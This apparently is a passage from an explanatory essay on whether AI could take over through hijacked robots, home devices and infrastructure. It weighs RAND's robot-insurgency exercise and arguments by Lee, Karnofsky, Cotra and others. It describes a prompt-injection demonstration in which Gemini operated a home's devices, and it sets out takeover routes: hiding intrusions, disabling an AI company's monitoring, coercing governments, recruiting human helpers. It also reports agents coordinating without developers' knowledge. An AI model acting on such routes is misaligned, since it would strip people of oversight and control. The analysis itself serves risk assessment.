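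He had directed control of a fleet, which is rare among the public cases, but the vacuums were too weak to give him much physical leverage. The greater danger was to privacy. DJI recovered quickly because it still controlled its servers and the vacuums could still receive updates. The case shows that someone without hostile aims or a large team can stumble on access to thousands of robots, and AI tools will probably make such discoveries more common.

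The other case involved an AI assistant that already had permission to operate a home. In *Invitation Is All You Need*, published in August 2025, the security researchers Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair manipulated Google's Gemini assistant through text it read for its user. In their demonstration, the assistant switched off lights, opened window shutters and turned on a boiler without the resident asking it to. Google said it knew of no malicious use of the technique and had strengthened its defences, partly by asking users to confirm sensitive actions.

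The demonstration took place in one home and the effects were small. The assistant was following instructions from the wrong person, not pursuing aims of its own. But the shutters and boiler worked as their makers intended and received a valid command from an assistant that the owner had authorised, so better security on those devices would not have helped.

### Access that people give to AI

An AI agent doesn't have to break into a device if the owner connects it. Owners have good reasons to do so, and people with limited mobility may benefit especially. Amazon's Alexa+ assistant, launched in 2025, can operate lights, thermostats and door locks, and Google has been bringing Gemini to its home speakers. Amazon's main safeguard for locks is a PIN that a user must speak before Alexa unlocks the door. The PIN works well against a stranger shouting through a window, but it would do less against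 the assistant itself because Amazon's software checks it.

Permissions also tend to grow. When Tesla put the chatbot Grok in its cars in July 2025, it said that Grok could not give the car commands. By the end of the year, an update let Grok set the destination. This matters little while a driver can ignore the route, but it would matter more in a car that drives itself. AI has the most control in driverless taxis, where it already does all the driving, but their driving software is much more specialised than an AI agent and cannot decide to pursue some other task.

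General AI models are beginning to control robots as well. In 2025, Google DeepMind introduced its Gemini Robotics models, which let robots follow requests in ordinary language. DeepMind says the model is supposed to consider whether an action is safe before taking it, while separate systems on the robot help it avoid collisions. Those separate systems are probably more reliable if the model misbehaves, because they don't depend on its judgement. However, they can't stop a robot from carrying the wrong object to the wrong place.

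In October 2025, the company 1X began taking orders for Neo, a humanoid home robot that costs about $20,000. If Neo cannot do a chore, an employee can steer it remotely with the owner's permission. The company says owners can put rooms off limits and have the software blur people in the operator's view. These measures protect owners fairly well against a nosy employee, but an intruder who gained the company's own access to the robots might be able to switch them off.

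In 2025, Siemens announced AI agents that can carry out whole automation tasks in factories, and said customers would choose which tasks to hand over. That choice is a safeguard, but it weakens if managers stop checking the results or engineers forget how to do the work themselves.

Access granted by owners would be a better starting point for an AI agent than a botnet. The agent's commands would look normal, so security software would be unlikely to block them. It could spend months learning how a home or factory works, which industrial intruders have had to do in secret. Owners would also pay for the electricity and repairs.

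Owners can also take this access away, which is its main weakness for an agent. An agent that used a factory's robots for another purpose would have to hide it or finish before anyone noticed. Switching off the AI is easy while people can still do the work by hand, but much harder once a warehouse has no staff who can run it manually, because the warehouse would then have to close. The safeguards makers describe mostly cover single actions, such as opening a door, and do little about this growing dependence.

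### RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour discussion exercise that RAND ran four times from the spring of 2025. Participants played senior members of the National Security Council, advising an American president after an AI had already taken control of robots, drones, vehicles and infrastructure. They first learned of a huge cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, but not who was behind it. A week later in the story, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had begun taking over factories.

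The designers wrote the AI's success into the story, so the exercise tests how people might respond and is no evidence that such an attack is likely. They set it between late 2025 and early 2026, a period that passed without anything similar. They chose the near future because AI is improving quickly and they wanted to explore what a crisis could look like in the short term. Two of the report's authors also worked on RAND's robotics paper, so the two publications are not independent assessments of the danger.

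The four groups had 50 participants in all, of whom only 17 were current or former government officials. The rest were analysts from RAND and other organisations. One group had a single official among its twelve members. The results are therefore a better guide to what informed people find difficult than to what an actual government would do.

The participants' greatest difficulty was deciding whom to blame. They wanted to prepare for conflict, perhaps around Taiwan, if China had launched the attack, but to work quickly with China to lock down networks if a rogue AI had done it, and they could hardly do both. This difficulty is realistic, because investigators still disagree about who attacked Poland's energy sites in December 2025. An AI agent might benefit from such confusion even if it had not planned to, since governments that suspected each other would be slower to act together.

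Shutting down the right machines was nearly as hard. Participants did not know which robots and control systems were vulnerable, or whether the government could switch off some without switching off all of them. They would have needed help from the companies, some of them abroad, that make and run the machines. They also worried about how a shutdown would affect people who depend on the machines. Once they knew that an AI was responsible, they wanted to understand its motives and communicate with it. Their ideas for fighting back ranged from isolating a data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics over a wide area.

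Two groups could not agree on what to tell the public. Some participants thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous robots themselves. Others feared that people would also wreck machines needed for the recovery. That fear seems reasonable, since few people could tell a hijacked delivery robot from one bringing medicine.

Smith and colleagues list what participants wanted ready before a crisis. The participants asked for experts, possibly from AI companies, who could quickly analyse an unfamiliar AI, and for communications that would still work if the AI had compromised the telephone network. They also wanted backups for essential services and a channel to China for discussing a rogue AI. Some measures would make sense whoever the attacker was, such as protecting critical infrastructure and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

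The planning is especially worthwhile because stopping a machine is usually easier than controlling it. That would help the defenders in this scenario, because they could gain time just by making the robots useless, while the AI would have to keep them working. Shutdown switches could make the robots easier to stop, but participants in two exercises raised concerns about security and civil rights. An intruder who gained control of a switch that officials could use remotely could stop every ambulance or delivery vehicle fitted with it. Some participants therefore wanted switches physically built into the machines. A simple button on the robot would be very hard to hack, but someone would have to get close enough to press it.

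## Is this route negligible or central to an AI takeover?

RAND designed an exercise in which an AI seized robots, drones and infrastructure, and asked what a government should do. The exercise did not settle whether an AI could use such machines to take over. Writers on AI risk disagree about this, partly because some have a catastrophe in mind and others a takeover. In a takeover, people would lose the power to decide what happens to them. That might happen with few deaths, and a catastrophe might kill millions of people without causing it.

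Most of these writers ask only what an AI could do if it wanted control. At present, AI seems unable to take it. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. Axios adds that AI would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, resisting shutdown and gaining access to real-world systems. Connected devices bear directly only on the last of these. But in July, five months after the safety report's February release, OpenAI's agents coordinated without their developers' knowledge, so AI may already be getting better at evading oversight.

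### Would more hacks add up to a takeover?

In *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats* (Understanding AI, 2023), the journalist Timothy B. Lee argued that a rogue AI would start without any physical resources and that intelligence alone would not supply them. His example is the physicist Leo Szilard, who realised in 1939 that a fission bomb was possible but could not build one by himself. The American government needed tens of thousands of workers and billions of dollars to do so, and in 1945 President Truman, not Szilard, decided how to use the bombs. Lee argued that an AI with a brilliant idea would also need a great deal of help, and that its helpers might end up in control of the result.

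Lee asked a cybersecurity expert to name the most important hacks with physical effects in the previous 15 years. The expert named Stuxnet, the Ukrainian blackout of 2015 and the 2021 ransomware attack that stopped the Colonial fuel pipeline in the United States for a few days. Lee concluded that if AI made such attacks 100 times more common and 10 times more damaging, they would still be "a nuisance rather than an existential threat".

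Three attacks in 15 years is one every five years, so a hundredfold increase would mean 20 a year. In one sense 2026 has already passed that rate, since CISA counted more than 100 targeted American water systems in July alone. But most of those attacks did far less harm than the three on Lee's list, and there is no public evidence that AI agents carried them out. So far, attacks have become more common much faster than they have become more damaging, which fits Lee's view.

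GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* offers a rougher way to check whether "nuisance" is the right word. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, estimates that a cyberattack on the American grid would have to cut off about 100 million people for roughly a week to cause $100 billion in damage. That is about 16.8 billion person-hours without power. The 2015 attack in Ukraine cut off 225,000 customers for at most six hours, or 1.35 million customer-hours. The attack GovAI describes would be about 12,000 times as large, which is consistent with its own estimate that such an attack would cause four orders of magnitude more disruption than any grid cyberattack on record.

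Together, Lee's two multipliers would make the Ukrainian blackout a thousand times larger. It would then be about a twelfth the size of GovAI's disaster, or a fifth if each customer was a household of two or three people. A blackout that large would endanger people who depend on ventilators. But neither it nor GovAI's disaster would come close to a takeover, because Americans would still be running their country when the power came back.

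The weak point in Lee's argument is the multipliers, which he chose for illustration rather than derived. GovAI found no single technical obstacle that would prevent the larger attack. The main limit seems to be the ability to organise and run a very large operation, and AI agents might supply some of that ability. According to *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026), agents that can conduct hacking campaigns by themselves would reduce the labour cost of attacks and make some damaging ones easier to carry out. Fear of escalation might still restrain governments, but it would not necessarily restrain an AI.

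Lee gives little weight to today's devices, but he thinks it matters a lot who controls future ones. He wants power plants and pipelines kept off the internet and controlled by staff on site, and he wants society to be careful about deploying driverless cars, humanoid robots and military drones. If nobody can secure driverless cars, he would consider limiting how many are on the road. These precautions follow from his argument, because if a takeover requires physical power, keeping that power in human hands is a good way to prevent one.

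### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

In his 2022 Cold Takes essay, Holden Karnofsky thinks AIs could defeat humanity even if none of them were cleverer than a skilled person, because there could be so many of them. He bases his estimate of their number on training a model taking far more computing than running it. He assumes that training the first human-level AI takes 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations a second. The computing used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or roughly 300 million years. Equivalently, the computers that trained the model could run several hundred million copies, over 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces, for about a year.

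Karnofsky asks readers to imagine many skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation through the internet. He suggests that they could earn money, recruit human allies, develop weapons, or infiltrate computers until they could "disable or control most others' equipment". They might also get humans, some of them unaware of the purpose, to manufacture robots with back doors. Equipment is one of several routes he describes, and his argument would hold even if that route failed. It therefore supports the claim that devices could contribute to a takeover more strongly than the claim that they are central to one.

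His phrase "disable or control" also covers two very different things. Intruders have often disabled equipment but rarely controlled it for long. Extra copies of an AI would not remove a plant's relief valves or its staff.

Karnofsky describes a more convincing version in which the AIs do not have to break in. He expects companies to deploy AIs throughout the economy because it is profitable, and thinks the AIs might come to operate large numbers of cars, robots and military drones. They could behave well for years while their access grew. Owners of homes and factories have already begun handing tasks to AIs, although only fairly minor ones so far. Better code signing or stronger passwords would offer little protection in this scenario, because the AIs would already have permission.

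Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, considers AI's lack of a body the best counterargument to the fear that it could take over. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he replies that AI could take control of existing machines, such as self-driving cars, and could also speed up robotics research or build its own robots. The cars are a poor example for now, because driverless fleets are still small and people have to repair them. Faster robotics research is a more serious possibility, because it could produce machines that do not yet exist.

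### Would many systems fail at once?

Lee's calculation adds up separate attacks, but a hundred attacks in one night would be worse than a hundred spread over a year, because towns can lend each other repair crews only if some of them are unharmed. In Axios' *The Big One* (2026), former American officials said that a series of smaller attacks could be as dangerous as one big attack if they caused data losses or company shutdowns on an unprecedented scale. Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary and CIA director, expected AI tools to be powerful enough to "paralyze a country".

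The CrowdStrike failure is the best evidence that many organisations can fail at once, but even it left more than 99 percent of Windows computers running. A country's essential services use equipment from many manufacturers, of different ages and with different settings. To stop most of these services at once, an attacker would need a separate way into each kind of system and would have to keep all of them secret until the attack.

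The more intrusions there are, the harder it is to keep them all hidden. If each had an independent 95 percent chance of staying hidden, the chance that all of them did would be 36 percent for 20 intrusions and 0.6 percent for 100. Finding one would not necessarily expose the rest, since investigators might blame an ordinary criminal. But it would give defenders something to search for elsewhere, as the FBI and EPA's warnings about water controllers did.

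Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes that warning signs may not help. He compares a takeover to a revolution, in which people mostly avoid doomed attacks but quickly start fighting when they see a chance of winning together. This is a good reason not to be reassured by a period without attacks. But an AI that waited to launch a single coordinated attack could not rehearse it on the real systems, and hackers' most ambitious industrial attacks, such as Triton, have often gone wrong. Practice on replicas would reduce such errors, but a replica of one plant would be of limited use in preparing to attack a thousand different ones.

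Other AIs might also obstruct a takeover. The economist Noah Smith argues in *Updated thoughts on AI risk* (Noahpinion, 2026) that no company has come close to a monopoly on AI, so if one system went rogue, people could probably use another to repair the damage. He admits that the AIs might all collude, or that the rogue one might lock people out of the machines. OpenAI's agents did cooperate with one another in July, but they were running in the same company's tests, and it would be a much bigger step for rival companies' models to cooperate against their users.

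### Is stopping machines enough?

*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) complains that ethicists who study military AI have concentrated on killer robots and neglected the risk of losing control. The complaint is reasonable, because software can do physical harm without a robot of its own. But to show that a threat to infrastructure is also a threat of takeover, someone would have to explain how broken machines would leave an AI in charge.

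Smith writes in Noahpinion that nearly all farm and food-processing machinery in rich countries depends on software, which he expects AI to write before long. An AI could then stop the machines, for example through "malicious updates", and he thinks people everywhere would begin to starve within a few weeks. The AI would not need to control what the machines do, so if his argument works, the difference between stopping machines and controlling them matters much less than the public cases suggest.

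The timing is implausible. The world usually stores several months' supply of grain, harvests come at different times in different countries, and many farmers in poorer countries use little machinery. Tractors also come from competing manufacturers, and many old ones cannot receive updates. A long stoppage could still cause a severe famine, because farmers who miss a harvest have to wait until the next season for another.

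Smith makes a stronger point about lost skills, which is that if AI writes all the software, too few programmers may be left to repair it. He cites an experiment by Anthropic in which developers who had learned a new skill with AI assistance scored 17 percent lower on a quiz than those who had coded by hand. A quiz taken soon after a lesson is weak evidence of what a profession will know in ten years. But the worry is sound, and it applies equally to plant operators who have stopped practising manual control.

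Smith thinks engineered diseases are a greater threat than this one, and that a robot uprising is "still a ways away". So writers who worry about AI's physical effects do not necessarily have connected devices in mind.

### Extinction, surrender and threats

RAND has published a sceptical study of AI and extinction, led by Michael Vermeer, who also led its robotics paper. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Vermeer says the team of three began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They examined nuclear war, disease and climate change, and found that wiping out humanity would be very hard but not impossible.

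The team concluded that an AI could cause human extinction only if it met four conditions. It would have to aim at extinction, control the key physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and be able to carry on without people. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) describes the last condition as surviving "without human maintainers".

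The study offers less support to sceptics about connected devices than it might seem to. Vermeer uses "key physical systems" to mean things like the means to launch nuclear weapons or the infrastructure for making chemicals. Controlling a million cameras would not count as controlling such systems. The team did not study hijacked cars, appliances or water systems as separate threats, so it concluded that physical control is necessary for extinction but did not establish how hard that control would be to get.

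Takeover also requires much less than extinction. The main objection in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, is that people who seize power seldom kill everyone. They show enough strength to end resistance. Its example is the Netherlands, which surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01 percent of the country's population. An AI that gained control this way could then pursue its other goals at its own pace.

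This objection is right about the goal but makes the means look too easy. When the Dutch surrendered after Rotterdam burned, the German army was already inside the country and could occupy it and enforce the surrender. An AI with only hacked equipment would have no soldiers. Ukraine is a better comparison for an attack on infrastructure alone. From October 2022, Russian missiles and drones caused far longer blackouts there than any hacker has, but the country went on fighting.

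A threat may still win smaller concessions, as RSIS argued about transport. A government facing a winter blackout, for example, might well agree to leave a data centre running. But the threat has to be believable, and the people receiving it have to expect the AI to stop once they comply. They would also learn that they had an enemy, and could start disconnecting equipment and looking for the AI's servers. Coercion through devices therefore seems more useful to an AI that already has other protection.

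The researcher Carl Shulman holds a position between the sceptics and those who think devices could decide the outcome. Patel (2023), in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, lists taking over physical infrastructure as one of several means Shulman discusses, alongside threats of mass destruction, robot armies and offers of technology to countries that cooperate. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Shulman emphasised cyberattacks because they would come early. By the time an AI was piloting armed robots or controlling territory, it would already have done many things it was not supposed to do. The most important hack might therefore be one that disabled the AI company's own monitoring rather than one that took over a pump or a car.

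An AI could also use connected devices to distract people or slow them down. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) warns that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger. It reports no consensus on which abilities could lead to a loss of control, and no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. A government busy restoring water and arguing over whom to blame could easily lose a week. The delay would help an AI only if it had something to finish in that time, such as moving to servers that nobody could switch off.

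### Human helpers instead of machines

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, fear a takeover far more than Lee does, but they also think an AI might not need connected devices. In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, from If Anyone Builds It, they argue that an AI could pay, trick, blackmail or ask people to act for it, much as crime bosses have run their operations from prison. A superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any person, might need only a couple of assistants with access to a laboratory. If they are right, securing every car and waterworks would not prevent a takeover.

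When OpenAI switched off its model GPT-4o, many users demanded it back, although the model had not been trying to build a following. This shows that people can become attached to an AI, but not that they would break the law for one, since asking a company to restore a product is legal and requires no sacrifice.

Lee replies in Understanding AI that an AI would need co-conspirators who would work for months or years and keep the secret from their friends and families. People trust those they have known for a long time and are more persuasive in person than by email, but an AI has no old friends and cannot meet anyone. It might trick some gullible people out of money or information, but Lee finds it hard to imagine many people being that loyal to it.

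His argument applies better to people who knowingly help an AI than to those who do so unknowingly. Amodei notes that people already do a lot for others they have never met, and that an AI could manipulate large numbers of people or simply pay them. A contractor who installs servers for a company that communicates by email is not a conspirator, even if the customer turns out to be an AI. Such help would probably become harder to find once the public knew that an AI was hiring. Until then, a paid electrician would be more useful to it than a thousand hijacked appliances, because the electrician can go where the AI asks and repair things.

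Yudkowsky and Soares still see some role for robots. They think software limits today's robots more than hardware does, and they expect companies to put AIs in charge of robot fleets voluntarily. In their view, the longer AI takes to become very capable, the more robots it will have to use. Lee makes the same point and concludes that society should be careful about deploying robots.

### Could an AI outlast the damage?

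Without robots or willing helpers, an AI that wrecked a country's infrastructure would also wreck the infrastructure it depends on. Lee observes in Understanding AI that electricity and internet services look automatic to customers but depend on large staffs constantly fixing things. If everyone at Google, Amazon, AT&T and Verizon died, he writes, the internet would soon stop, along with any AI that relied on it. Robots would not solve the problem, since they also break down and need people to repair them.

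*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* adds that an AI needs a constant supply of electricity and people do not. A data centre's backup generators usually have fuel for a day or a few days. Many people would die in a long national blackout, but humanity lived without electric power until the nineteenth century, so people would survive the loss of the grid for longer than an AI would.

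An AI would have reason to avoid such a contest by doing selective damage. Karnofsky suggests in Cold Takes that a fairly modest property, safe from shutdown, could house a huge population of AIs. Servers often run for several years, so a well-supplied site might get through a crisis lasting months. It could not last indefinitely without new chips, which require one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. The AI would eventually need people to work for it again or machines to replace them.

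AIs could still take over despite that dependence. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra of METR argued in January 2026 that AIs could plausibly take over the world and keep robust control while people still did key physical tasks. She thinks AIs that still needed people could not kill everyone, because they would destroy themselves too. The need for human maintenance is a strong argument against early human extinction but a weaker one against takeover, since many rulers have stayed in power while depending on people who grow food and mend roads.

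But those rulers had police and soldiers, and an AI would need some equivalent to force people to keep working. How much force that would take depends on how many workers the AI needs. In her 2026 debate with Lee, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AIs. She says that if the number fell to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough.

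Lee agrees that the number will fall but not that it will soon be so small. He imagines a society in which an AI makes all the decisions and people wear cameras and take instructions through earpieces. He thinks this society would still need tens of millions of people because so many jobs are scattered across the world. A mine in Chile needs somebody there even if robots do 99 percent of the work. He also hopes that people would refuse to live like that.

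In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo describes AIs coaching unskilled workers through construction tasks by phone as a possible step towards an economy run by robots. An AI could then hire almost anyone, so workers would be easier to replace and a strike by specialists would threaten it less, but the work would require no fewer people.

### How soon could robots replace the maintainers?

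Cotra calls AI self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself after every human had died. That would mean running the power stations, mines and chip factories with robots. In Planned Obsolescence she wrote that AI might become self-sufficient within five years and was more likely than not to do so within ten. Lee puts the chance at under 10 percent within 20 years, with a median estimate of 50 years and a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

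Cotra and Lee both accept that humanoid robots are not yet very useful, but one of their disagreements is about why. Cotra thinks the main problem is the robots' software, which AI companies are improving quickly. If she is right, robots already in service could become much more capable without new hardware. Lee thinks the bodies are also inadequate, especially the hands, since a human hand has many touch sensors and can pick something up without crushing it. He adds that a human body can work for decades and heal after a cut, whereas a prototype robot may need repairs after a few days.

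Lee's experience as a reporter has made him cautious about how quickly robots will spread. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where Starship's small robots were delivering lunches, and wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still uncommon, even though they needed no major breakthrough. He thinks that once a humanoid robot has all the abilities of a person, it would take 10 to 20 years to reach hundreds of millions of affordable ones.

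Cotra asked whether one should simply extrapolate if production of good robots were doubling every year. If humanoid sales doubled each year from about 7,000 in 2025, they would exceed 14 million in 2036, bringing the total sold to nearly 29 million. That total is in the range of the tens of millions of workers Cotra thinks AI depends on, and it would be reached at about the date she predicts. But the calculation assumes that each robot replaces one worker and that none wears out. If robots lasted only two years, about 21 million of the 29 million would still be working, and people would have to repair or replace the rest.

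Knowledge could be another obstacle. Lee suspects that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because much of what the workers know is not written down. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on much of this knowledge by then because it is profitable, and that more capable AIs could work out the rest by trial and error. Her reply is persuasive for chip factories, where the profits are enormous, but less so for the thousands of minor suppliers of parts and materials, few of which have the same incentive to automate.

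An AI would have trouble building such an industry in secret. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure* makes this point too, noting that people could attack a conventional robotic infrastructure before it was complete. But companies and governments are already building robots openly, for profit and for military advantage, and nobody would attack a factory for making useful machines. By the time anyone had a reason to attack the robots, much of the economy might depend on them.

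Cotra also thinks very capable AIs could do without robots by directing laboratory research until they have tiny machines that can copy themselves. Lee doubts that intelligence alone could produce such machines quickly, and their disagreement does not depend on the connected devices in use today.

Lee and Cotra largely agree about what to watch, at least on robots. Lee would change his mind if cheap, reliable humanoids began to spread, even ones with poor hands, because people could redesign other machines to suit them. If automation spread mostly through specialised robots, he would take that as a sign that people were still doing the last 1 percent of each job. Cotra would watch for any automation of power stations and chip factories, and wants researchers to work out how many people each step of AI production needs and track the number over time.
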